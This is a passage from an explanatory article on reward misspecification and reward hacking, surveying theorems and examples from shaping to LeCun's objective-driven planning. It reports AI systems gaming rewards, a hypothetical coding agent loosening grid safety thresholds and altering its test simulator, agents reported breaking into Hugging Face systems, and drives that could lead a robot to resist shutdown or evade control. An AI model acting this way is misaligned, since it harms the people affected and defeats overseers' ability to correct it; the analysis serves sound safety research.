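### What the theorem does not cover

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimum of the designer's original reward, even if that reward is wrong. Suppose the designer of the invented race leaves the targets in the score and adds a potential for distance along the course, set to zero at the start and the finish. Circling in the lagoon still has a return of 33.7, and finishing still has a return of 8.2. If the designer instead removes the targets from the reward and keeps only the bonus and the potential, circling has a return of zero, so any positive bonus makes finishing the better choice. The theorem doesn't determine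 which rewards are ends and which are only there to guide learning, so the designer has to decide.

It also concerns the best policy, not how training gets there. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) studied agents that learn by estimating the future reward from each action. He proved that giving such an agent potential-based rewards has the same effect as adding the potentials to its initial estimates and giving it no extra rewards. Given the same experience, the two agents correct their estimates by the same amounts, and they behave identically under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions. A potential is thus a first guess about future reward that experience can correct. If the guess is too pessimistic, the time the agent needs to find the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In *RECREG* (2026), a study of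 safe learning, one of two potential-based schemes slightly destabilised training in a small grid world and led to a suboptimal policy, while the other did well.

Sources differ on how far practice has followed the theory. Parr tells his students that after the 1999 paper "everybody changed how they do shaping", although he adds that people sometimes leave out the discount. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) finds that work on robots has mostly kept to direct shaping, which rewards the agent with Φ itself at every step instead of with the improvement in Φ. Direct shaping does not guarantee that the agent will avoid loops or standing still in a state with a high Φ. Engineers may avoid these problems if they tune the weights and watch the results.

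Another remedy is to limit how often an agent can receive a bonus. *ELLA* (2021) trains agents to follow instructions made up of smaller tasks, and gives the bonus for each kind of small task at most once per attempt. If the agent completes the whole instruction, the method subtracts its bonuses at the end, so a successful run has the same return as it would without them. In the invented race, rewarding each of the lagoon's three targets only once would make them worth less than 3 in total, and the best plan would be to collect all three and go on to the finish.

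### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an environment with three states in which a very small misplaced bonus can do serious harm. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal, which is only a means and has a reward of −1. From there the agent can stay put or move to the terminal goal, which is the real end and has a large reward, *M*. The next step takes it back to the common state.

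Marklund and colleagues compare policies by their average reward per step over unlimited time. The best policy always moves on and averages ε(*M* − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step. If *M* is 100 and ε is 1/100, a round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns a reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step.

Suppose the written reward is correct except at the instrumental goal, where it is *M*/20. With the same numbers, that is 5 instead of the intended −1. An agent that stays there collects 5 at every step, while an agent that keeps making the round trip collects 105 in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step. The optimal policy for the written reward is therefore to reach the instrumental goal and stay there. Its average intended reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

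Under the written reward, one visit to the terminal goal is still worth twenty times as much as one step at the instrumental goal. But each visit commits the agent to about a hundred steps in the common state, where it earns nothing, while it can stay at the instrumental goal without any wait. A much smaller mistake would also make staying there optimal. With these numbers, any written reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal is enough, which is less than 1% of the reward for the terminal goal.

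Marklund and colleagues state the general result in terms of the value of a state, which here means how much more reward than average the best policy can expect from it. The instrumental goal has a low reward but a high value, because the terminal goal is one step away. They say that a written reward conflates reward and value if, apart from its scale and zero point, it equals

$$(1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s)$$

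where *r* is the intended reward, *V*∗ is the value and β is a number above 0 and at most 1. However small a minimum one sets for β, the theorem says, the optimal policy for the written reward earns the worst possible average once *M* is large enough and ε small enough. The proof asks for *M* above 9/β² and ε below β/3, so a β of 0.1 would call for *M* above 900. These bounds are generous, and with *M* at 100 and ε at 1/100, a β just over 0.02 already does it.

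The value of a state is also the best potential one could choose under the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. The same values can therefore help or harm the agent, depending on how the designer turns them into rewards. If the agent is rewarded with the difference in value between one state and the next, it gets no extra reward for staying at the instrumental goal and keeps losing 1 per step. If it is rewarded with the value of the state it is in, it gains by staying there.

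A designer who shapes a reward by hand can easily reward means in the second way. Marklund and colleagues are more concerned with rewards that engineers fit to human choices, where the same confusion can arise unintentionally. If Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and care about her health. A common method of reward learning assumes that people compare only the rewards within the options they see. If people also consider where each option leads, the learned reward includes the value of the states that follow. In the extreme case, when people compare single steps, the method recovers the value function. In the three-state environment, an *M* only slightly above 1 is then enough to produce the worst outcome.

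Marklund and colleagues proved these failures only for the three-state environment. They expect similar trouble in environments with two properties: some states have a high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, and others have a high value and can be visited often but have rewards well below average. They leave a general theorem to future work and warn that their definition of conflation is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings. The boat race has the first property, since a boat can finish only once, but it fits the second poorly because the lagoon was not on the way to anything.

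Their closest real example comes from experiments that Ibarz and colleagues published in 2018, in which an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a learned reward. The player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. The learned reward function rewarded the agent for reaching the top rung, and the trained agent stayed there indefinitely.

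Another example, a hypothetical one, involves an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists treat the disorder by asking a patient to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. An AI therapist whose reward included these short abstentions could collect it from the same patient session after session, but would lose this source of reward if the patient were cured and stopped coming. Marklund and colleagues expect that a well-meaning provider would notice and fix this, and that the system might then collect reward for some other intermediate step that also needed fixing.

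## How far the result can fall from the intent

People often combine three claims when they say that maximising a slightly wrong reward can take behaviour arbitrarily far from what the designer wanted. The first is that the written and intended rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The second is that the loss of intended value has no fixed limit. The third and strongest is that a designer could rule out disaster only by specifying an impractical amount of information. Researchers have proved a version of each, but from different assumptions, so one can accept the first claim and still doubt that the third applies to any real machine.

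### Two rewards that disagree about a pair of policies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned the claim about rankings into a definition. Let $J_1$ be the expected return under the written reward and $J_2$ the expected return under the intended one. The pair of rewards is hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

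An optimiser that moves from π to π′ raises the written return and lowers the intended one. If no two policies are related in this way, the pair of rewards is unhackable. A pair can be unhackable even if two policies earn the same return under one reward and different returns under the other. The definition is relative to a particular environment and set of policies.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is one of the eight possible choices of which rooms to clean. If each clean room is worth 1 to the owner, but the written reward gives 1 each for only the attic and the bedroom, the robot has no reason to clean the kitchen. Still, switching to a policy with a higher written reward never lowers the intended reward, so the pair of rewards is unhackable. If the written reward counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning just the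 attic has a higher written reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (1 versus 0) but a lower intended reward (1 versus 2).

Rounding can have the same effect. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner and the written reward gives 1 for each, the pair of rewards is unhackable, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the written reward still ranks cleaning the attic and the bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone, although those two rooms are worth only 2.5 to the owner. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a designer can leave out details as long as the omitted details together do not outweigh any single detail that remains.

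A designer who checked all eight deterministic policies would conclude that leaving only the kitchen out of the written reward was safe, but this can fail when a policy sets a probability of cleaning each room. Suppose one policy always cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, and cleans the attic 99 times out of 100. Its expected written reward is 1.99 and its expected intended reward is 2.99. A second policy always cleans the attic and the bedroom and never cleans the kitchen, which earns 2 under both rewards. An optimiser that moves from the first policy to the second gains 0.01 in written reward and loses 0.99 in intended reward.

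Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two non-trivial reward functions that are unhackable on a set of policies containing an open set must rank the policies in that set in the same order. A reward function is trivial if all the policies in the set have the same return. A set of policies is open if any policy in it stays in the set after any sufficiently small change to its action probabilities.

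The shorter version in the paper's abstract, that two rewards "can only be unhackable if one of them is constant", leaves out equivalent pairs. Multiplying a reward by 5 or adding a potential-based shaping reward produces a different function that is still unhackable with respect to the original. But a written reward that is neither constant nor a perfect ranking must rank some pair of policies incorrectly.

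The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, because the set of policies whose written return is within some small distance of the best contains an open set. The set of nearly deterministic policies also contains one. The two cleaning robots above earn written rewards within 0.01 of each other and of the best possible.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof depends on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum. The visit count of a state and an action, $F^\pi(s,a)$, is the number of times that policy π is expected to take that action in that state, with later visits counting for less. A policy's expected return is each reward multiplied by its visit count, added up:

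$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

One can therefore draw each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. For a given reward function, policies with the same return lie on one flat surface, and the surfaces for different returns are parallel. The written and intended reward functions each have their own set of surfaces. If the two sets are not parallel to each other, a surface from one crosses a surface from the other at any given point, and the two surfaces divide the space around that point into four wedges. In one wedge, the written return is higher than at the crossing point and the intended return is lower.

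An open set of policies fills a small region of this space in every direction the environment allows, so it includes policies in that wedge. The wedge disappears only if the two families are parallel. Then the two returns either rise in the same direction, which makes the rewards equivalent, or in opposite directions, which makes them hackable everywhere.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which deals mainly with errors in an agent's model of the world, proves the same theorem using the slopes of the two returns instead. If some small change to a policy raises one return and lowers the other, the pair is hackable. If no policy in the set allows such a change, the two returns rise and fall together, so they rank the policies the same way.

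The result is more favourable for a finite set of policies, which does not allow arbitrarily small changes from one policy to another. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any reward function and any finite set of policies, some other non-trivial reward function is unhackable with respect to the first without being equivalent to it. This covers the set of all deterministic policies, which is finite if the states and actions are. The idea is to alter the reward gradually until it is about to reverse the order of two policies. At that point the two policies are tied, which is harmless.

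*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds to the original theorem the missing condition that the visit counts must not all lie on a single line. The simplest exception is a set of two policies, A and B. If the intended reward ranks A above B, a nontrivial written reward either agrees and is equivalent to it, or disagrees and is hackable. This small correction does not change the wider conclusion.

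The finite result doesn't help a designer much in practice, because it guarantees that some unhackable reward exists but not that this reward is a simplification of the intended one, meaning one that changes the ranking only by adding ties. Some reward functions have no non-trivial simplification, even if the agent is limited to deterministic policies. Skalse and colleagues worked through an environment with two states, two actions and therefore four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce 12 of the 24 possible orderings of these policies. In each of the 12, a designer can safely tie certain pairs of policies, but tying any three makes the reward trivial.

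### What hackability leaves out

The definition counts any reversal, however small and however unlikely the optimiser is to find it. Skalse and colleagues call it "arguably too strict". The definition is also symmetric, so a policy with a low written return and a very high intended return is enough to make a pair hackable. For example, a reward for clean dishes is hackable partly because some policies would solve climate change, although they remark that an agent is very unlikely to do so while learning to wash dishes.

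They are more concerned about simple policies of this kind because training may pass through them early, when the written and intended returns are both still rising. Designers may then come to trust the written reward shortly before the intended return drops.

A designer might hope to reward a robot only for washing dishes and leave everything else people value out of the reward function. This reward does not rank all policies as a person's full values would, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues applies, and the pair formed by the dish reward and those full values is hackable. That does not mean the robot will do anything worse than wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that, with some care, engineers have so far usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

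### When the intended return starts to fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used the same geometry to study when further optimisation of the written reward starts to lower the intended return. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. In this setting, it predicts that the intended return first rises and then falls as optimisation continues.

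In a finite environment, the visit counts of all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction in this space. The angle between two reward functions measures how far apart they are, after removing any part of each that cannot affect the ranking of policies. If the angle is zero, the rankings are the same. An optimiser that always takes the steepest path moves straight in the direction of the written reward until it reaches a face, then slides along the face in whichever direction raises the written return fastest.

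Increasing the written reward can reduce the intended one, as a walk on flat ground shows. The written reward is the distance a walker has gone east, and the intended reward is the distance east plus the distance north. The directions that increase the two rewards fastest are 45 degrees apart. The walker goes 3 km east, and both rewards reach 3. A wall then blocks the way, running 2 km south for every 1 km east. The walker follows it because it still leads east. After another 2 km east, the written reward is 5, but the walker has also gone 4 km south, so the intended reward has fallen to 1.

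If the wall had run more gently south, the intended reward would have kept rising, but it could still fall at each new wall. Karwowski and colleagues show that the gain in written reward per unit of distance decreases along a steepest path, so the path turns further from the direction of the written reward as it goes on. Falls therefore become more likely the longer one optimises, and are less likely if the two rewards are close together to begin with. An abrupt turn at a wall might also explain some sudden drops of the kind Pan and colleagues saw.

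To find out how common such falls are, they generated thousands of small environments, including grids, branching trees and random tables of up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the intended reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten written rewards at various distances from the intended one. The intended return rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

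Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that practically all of these pairs were hackable. Yet in about four-fifths of them, intended return never fell while an optimiser raised the written return as far as it could. The 19.3% figure comes from random rewards in toy environments. Designers do not choose rewards at random, and real environments are far larger, so the figure for real projects could be higher or lower.

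Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop. It requires the designer to know that the angle between the written and intended rewards is at most some θ. Optimisation should stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert F^{\pi_{i+1}} - F^{\pi_i} \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert$$

The left side is the written return the next step would gain, divided by how far it would move the visit counts. On the right, $MR_1$ is the part of the written reward that affects the ranking of policies, and the bars stand for its length. On flat ground this length is 1, so the walker should stop when a kilometre of walking would gain less than sin θ kilometres of easting.

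Walking straight east gains 1 km per kilometre, and following the wall gains about 0.45 km. If θ is 45 degrees, sin θ is about 0.71, which is more than 0.45, so the walker stops at the wall with an intended reward of 3, the highest available on this path. If θ is 20 degrees, sin θ is about 0.34, which is less than 0.45, so the walker continues. Continuing is safe because following this wall still makes progress in every direction within 20 degrees of east.

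The rule is cautious because the designer knows the size of the angle but not its direction. If the intended reward had been distance east plus distance south, following the wall would have worked very well, but a walker with θ at 45 degrees would still have stopped. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in the intended return, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

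The rule also requires θ to be an upper bound on the true angle. If the true angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that a designer could estimate the angle by evaluating the intended reward directly, at some expense, for example with expert judgement. Designers who have forgotten a consideration altogether most need the rule, but they are also likely to underestimate the angle.

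### How much value the designer can lose

None of this limits the size of the loss or shows that it can be large. Doing either requires an assumption about the intended reward, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) take one from economics in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and more of any of them is better. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a written reward that increases with some of the attributes and leaves out at least one.

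If the robot's optimisation settles on some state of the world, every attribute omitted from the written reward is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the reward includes, and earn more written reward, so the optimisation would not have settled.

Suppose someone must divide 10 units between *x* and *y*, and the intended value is ln *x* + ln *y*, where ln is the natural logarithm. The best division is five units each, which is worth 3.22. A written reward that counts only *x* puts *y* at its floor:

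| Lowest possible *y* | *x* at the written optimum | Intended value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.99 | −2.30 |
| 0.0001 | 9.9999 | −6.91 |

The second row has less than 0.01 more of *x* than the first, but its intended value is 4.6 lower. Each further hundredfold cut in the floor lowers the intended value by about another 4.6, without limit.

This is an instance of their main theorem, adapted to amounts that must be positive. For any level of intended value, however low, a robot that fully optimises the written reward will end up at or below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The theorem requires that, for every level of value, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is closed and bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely explain this as meaning that pushing the world too far in any direction makes the result either impossible or undesirable.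 The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. It holds, for example, if each attribute matters less and less relative to the resources it uses as one gets more of it, and some more technical requirements are met.

The loss from leaving out *y* depends heavily on the shape of the intended value function. If it were √*x* + √*y*, an even split would be worth 4.47 and putting everything into *x* would be worth 3.16, so the loss could never exceed 1.31. The loss in the table is unlimited because the logarithm has no lowest value. Some things people care about, such as breathable air, may behave like the logarithm near zero, but others have a natural worst case. If a cleaning robot's reward omits the vases, the most damage it can do to them is to break them all.

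The theorem also assumes that the robot keeps optimising to the end. A robot that starts with 2 units of *x* and 8 of *y*, worth 2.77, helps its owner at first. The intended value rises to 3.22 at the even split, returns to 2.77 when *x* reaches 8, and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a model of a recommendation system whose designers cared about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. They tried every pair of the four as the written reward, and in each case the system eventually left its designers worse off than at the start.

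Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two changes to the set-up would remove the problem in theory. One is for the robot to hold every omitted attribute constant. If it starts with 2 units of *x* and 4 of *y*, with 4 units unused, it can raise *x* to 6 without changing *y*, which raises the intended value from 2.08 to 3.18. But the robot would need some way to identify the attributes its designers omitted, and they acknowledge that this is hard.

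The other change is to have the person regularly replace the written reward with one that covers whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the person to react. If the robot might waste something, the person can guarantee no better outcome than switching it off immediately. The method also fails if the robot interferes with the person's ability to change the reward.

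### How much a designer would have to specify

In practice, people replace rewards that go wrong, so an omission matters most if it does serious harm before anyone can correct it. To prevent such harm, a designer would have to get the reward right enough in advance. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that this would usually take a prohibitive amount of information for a sufficiently capable agent. They consider what they call consequentialist rewards, which depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about.

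Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid, with a reward based on the number of outages and on periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. To keep passing the tests, it changes the simulator. Both changes raise the reward and make a catastrophic blackout more likely. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but Marklund and colleagues argue there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

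The definition of a catastrophe compares two kinds of ignorance. An uninformed policy is one chosen without any information about the environment or what the designer wants. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there. The best expected value that an uninformed policy can achieve is called the contemporary value. An uninformed reward function also contains no information about what the designer wants, but the agent that maximises it knows the environment perfectly. The best expected value achievable this way is called the primordial value. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, so its designers would much prefer the robot that fell over.

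Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold somewhere between these two. In a follow-up, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), they explain why they do not measure from the best or the worst possible result. An agent can fall well short of the best policy and still be useful, while the worst policy is what a malicious agent would choose. They are worried about agents that do harm while pursuing something else, as people harm animals when they cut down a rainforest.

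The follow-up replaces the two baselines with the value of deploying no agent and the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. The first is usually much higher, partly because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. Knocking over a vase is worse than deploying no agent, but it is not a catastrophe because it undoes very little of that work.

The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* is a lower limit on the information that the written reward $\hat r$ must contain about the intended reward $r^*$ if a fully capable agent is to reach the safety threshold $V^\dagger$:

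$$I(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Vert\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is the mutual information between the two rewards, in bits. A fixed-length message conveying what the designer wants must have at least this many bits. On the right, *p* is the greatest chance, averaged over the possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one outcome if it tried. The other factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability $V^\dagger$ and one that does so with the much smaller probability $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$. Here $\bar V$ is the primordial value and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the value when an agent maximises the best uninformed reward. The divergence grows as the second probability approaches zero.

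Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a simplified case. Suppose the possible outcomes fall into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. One outcome in 100 is safe. Once the agent has learned which group is attainable, it picks the outcome in that group with the highest written reward. To make this outcome safe half the time, the designer must rank a safe outcome first in about half of the groups, because any group might be the attainable one. Raising the chance of safety from 1% to 50% takes about 2.33 bits of information per group, or 2,330 bits in all, and most of that information concerns groups that turn out to be unattainable.

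Whether the total is impractical depends on the values put into the formula and on how the information is supplied. With a million groups and one safe outcome in 100, the total is about 290 kilobytes. That is small for a computer file, but a person supplying it through choices between two options would have to make over two million of them, since each choice conveys at most one bit. With a billion groups and one safe outcome in 2^1000, the total would be about 62 gigabytes, or half a trillion choices.

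Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger totals for the coding agent. They estimate that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. However, the theorem requires only enough information to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far less than a full description of one. If a large share of outcomes are safe, a few bits are enough. The estimate therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are among those a very capable agent could reach, which nobody has measured.

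The theorem assumes that the intended rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one blackout is bad would not help predict whether the next one is.

Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption in a second theorem, where outcomes fall into known clusters and every outcome in a cluster has the same reward. The limit then depends on how easily the agent can reach a cluster instead of a single outcome. If similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, clustering doesn't change the total. But the clusters' rewards are still independent of one another, whereas a person who dislikes blackouts probably also dislikes gas leaks, for similar reasons. A short statement of those reasons could cover many clusters. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work, so the theorem doesn't show that human preferences in particular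 are too long to write down.

Neither this proof nor the others depend on how the designer produced the written reward, which could be a program that counts passed tests, a neural network fitted to human choices, or a mixture. Skalse and colleagues assume only two rewards that rank policies differently, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only a reward that omits something. Learning a reward from data may bring it closer to the intended one, but the theorems still apply if the learned reward is then fixed and remains imperfect.

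### Limits on the optimiser

All of the worst results so far involve an optimiser that goes as far as it can. Marklund and colleagues also proved that a weaker one can do better than an uninformed policy, even if the written reward contains very little information. In this version, the agent starts from the best uninformed policies and chooses a probability distribution *P* over policies that maximises

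$$\lambda \cdot (\text{expected written reward}) - d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\Vert\,P_0)$$

where $P_0$ spreads its probability evenly over those starting policies. The second term is a penalty for moving away from them, and λ sets how strongly the agent optimises. For any positive number of bits, however small, there is a written reward containing no more than that much information, and a value of λ, for which the expected intended value is above the contemporary value. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others.

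Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. It is only an existence claim, so it gives no method for finding the right λ or reward and no guarantee that the improvement will be large. Engineers already use two rough versions of it when they train language models, by penalising changes from the original model and by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues add that a system trained this way and then frozen is not explicitly maximising anything when people use it, and they leave open when such systems are safe.

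Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan define reward hacking using the correlation between the written and intended rewards over the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. This correlation also helps show how far an optimiser can safely go. Suppose it is ρ, which is greater than zero, and rescale both rewards so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. The written reward is then ρ times the intended reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the intended reward and has a variance of 1 − ρ². A new policy can raise the average written reward by earning more of the intended reward or by seeking out situations where the remainder is high.

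The remainder can contribute only so much unless the new policy visits very different situations. If the average written reward rises by *g*, the average intended reward must rise by at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here χ² measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each situation. It is the average of the squared proportional changes in frequency, weighted by the reference policy's frequencies.

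If the correlation is 0.8, χ² is 1 and the written reward rises by 1 standard deviation, the intended reward rises by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the lower limit is −0.25, so the intended reward may have fallen. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in some situation and the new policy spends half its time there, with everything else reduced in proportion, χ² is about 24. The written reward would then have to rise by almost three standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. A car that waits on a slip road for ten minutes is in such a situation, since ordinary drivers hardly ever do this.

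This explains why it can help to penalise a policy for reaching situations that the reference policy rarely visits. It is consistent with the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, since two rewards with a correlation of 0.8 are still hackable, but the reversals cannot do much damage while χ² stays small. To use the formula, a designer needs a reference policy that is already acceptable and a way to judge the intended reward in the situations that policy visits.

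If the new policy reaches situations that the reference policy never visits, χ² is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Marklund and colleagues point out that rewarding outcomes is attractive because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it. No existing policy cures cancer, so an agent that succeeded would have to reach situations that the reference policy never visits, where the guarantee does not apply.

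## Fixed costs in planning systems

A planner predicts where its actions would lead and scores those predictions with a cost function before it acts, so it can aim for a situation that no existing policy has reached. This makes a cost function more like an instruction in a planner than in other systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that advanced AI should be a planner of this kind, with a cost that nothing can alter.

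### One planning cycle

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, described how such a system would choose its actions. A perception module turns sensor readings into a representation, a list of numbers that summarises the state of the world. The planner imagines a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the state after each one. The planner then looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost:

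$$C(a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}) = D(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} G(s_t)$$

Here *D* is the task cost, which measures how far the last predicted state is from the goal. *G* is the guardrail cost, which penalises danger in every state along the way.

Suppose a robot has to carry hot tea to a table 6 metres away, and a person is standing on the straight line between them. The task cost is 1 for each metre still to go when the plan ends. The guardrail adds 10 for each step the robot spends within a metre of a person.

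| Plan | Metres short of the table | Steps near the person | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight ahead | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Wait | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Go round | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The robot takes only the first step of each plan, then looks at the room again and makes a new plan, so it can change course if the person moves. Control engineers call this model predictive control, and LeCun says his scheme is identical to it.

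If a guardrail is one term in a summed cost, other terms can outweigh it, even if the guardrail is permanent. Suppose furniture blocks the way round and the designer has set the task cost at 10 per metre instead of 1. Waiting then has a total cost of 60 and going straight ahead has a total cost of 20, so the robot carries the hot tea past the person. A hard constraint would rule this plan out at any task cost, but the designer would also have to decide how to handle uncertainty. LeCun's scheme allows planning for either the average case or the worst case. If a plan has a 1% chance of one step near a person, that risk adds 0.1 to the plan's cost in the average case and 10 in the worst case. A constraint that forbade any possibility of coming near someone might prevent the robot from ever leaving the kitchen.

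With a better world model that predicts how people react, the robot could plan to drive at the person fast enough that she jumps aside before it comes within a metre. This plan reaches the table without a penalised step, so it has a lower cost (0) than the way round, even though the guardrail works exactly as its designer wrote it.

### An unchangeable cost

LeCun set out the full design in a position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, quotes its passages on the "intrinsic cost", a module that reads the current or predicted state and returns a single number for the agent's "discomfort". Designers would build basic drives into this module. The cost might be low when a legged robot is standing up, its battery is full or people nearby are happy,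 and high when the robot is close to a fire or holding a dangerous tool. LeCun says the module must not learn and must be closed to outside modification, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

Other modules affect the agent's choices even when the intrinsic cost module is fixed. The critic learns to estimate intrinsic costs further in the future, and its estimates can be wrong even if the intrinsic cost is correct for every state. The configurator prepares the other modules for each task and may modulate the intrinsic cost so that the agent behaves differently at different times. This can change the balance between the drives while the formula stays the same.

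Planning a long task in levels creates costs that no designer wrote. In the Harvard lecture, LeCun gives the example of a trip from his New York office to Paris. At the top level the cost is the distance to Paris, and the best plan starts by going to an airport. Distance to the airport then becomes the cost for the level below, where the plan is to take a taxi, and so on, down to getting out of the chair. LeCun puts guardrails at every level. Each guardrail has to be written in the terms its level uses to describe the world, because a rule about keeping a metre away from people, for example, has no meaning at the level where the system compares airlines.

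LeCun restated the case for fixed objectives in February 2026, in a dispute with fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Bengio had told the AI Impact Summit in Delhi that AI systems should make predictions without having goals, because goals could bias them in dangerous ways. LeCun replied in a post, which the blog *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces, that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He agreed that large language models are unsafe, but said this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. He wrote that in the systems he recommends, "by construction, the system *must* fulfill the goal we give it" and must also obey the guardrails. The Hindustan Times article *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence* reports that he said at the same summit that agents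 cannot exist without predicting the consequences of their actions.

The claim is right about how a planner chooses. The planner selects an action only because the plan containing it scored well, so it has no habits copied from people that could override the cost. But it fulfils the goal as the code expresses it, in the states that its world model predicts, and only as well as its search can manage. Some of the search methods LeCun lists, such as following the slope of the cost downhill, can stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best available.

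Bengio and LeCun agree more than their exchange suggests. At Davos in January 2026, Bengio described a "scientist AI" that makes honest predictions without favouring any outcome and could act as a guardrail on other systems (Digital Watch, *Next Phase of Intelligence*, 2026). The world model in LeCun's design also predicts without a goal of its own. They disagree about whether to connect such a predictor to a cost and a search.

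LeCun has since applied a similar argument to language-model agents. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. The incident isn't a test of his own design, which works differently. But if he is right about the agents, doing exactly as asked didn't prevent the break-in, and safety depended entirely on the sandboxes.

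### What should the cost compute?

LeCun accepts that a lot depends on what the cost contains. According to The Decoder, he thinks how well a machine's morality is aligned will depend on how humans define its goals and guardrails. Byrnes objects that nobody has said what the definition should be. The 2022 paper names drives in a few phrases but gives no code for them, and Byrnes argues that an agent built from those phrases would probably try to escape human control.

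Byrnes first considers hunger, pain and curiosity, which the paper lists as likely drives. A robot whose cost rises as its battery runs down has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it. It might charm its owners, or arrange to reach a power supply without asking. Pain and curiosity give it similar reasons, since people might hurt it or leave it with nothing new to do. He thinks deleting these drives would not be enough. The system may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a wish to design a better solar cell gives an agent some reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

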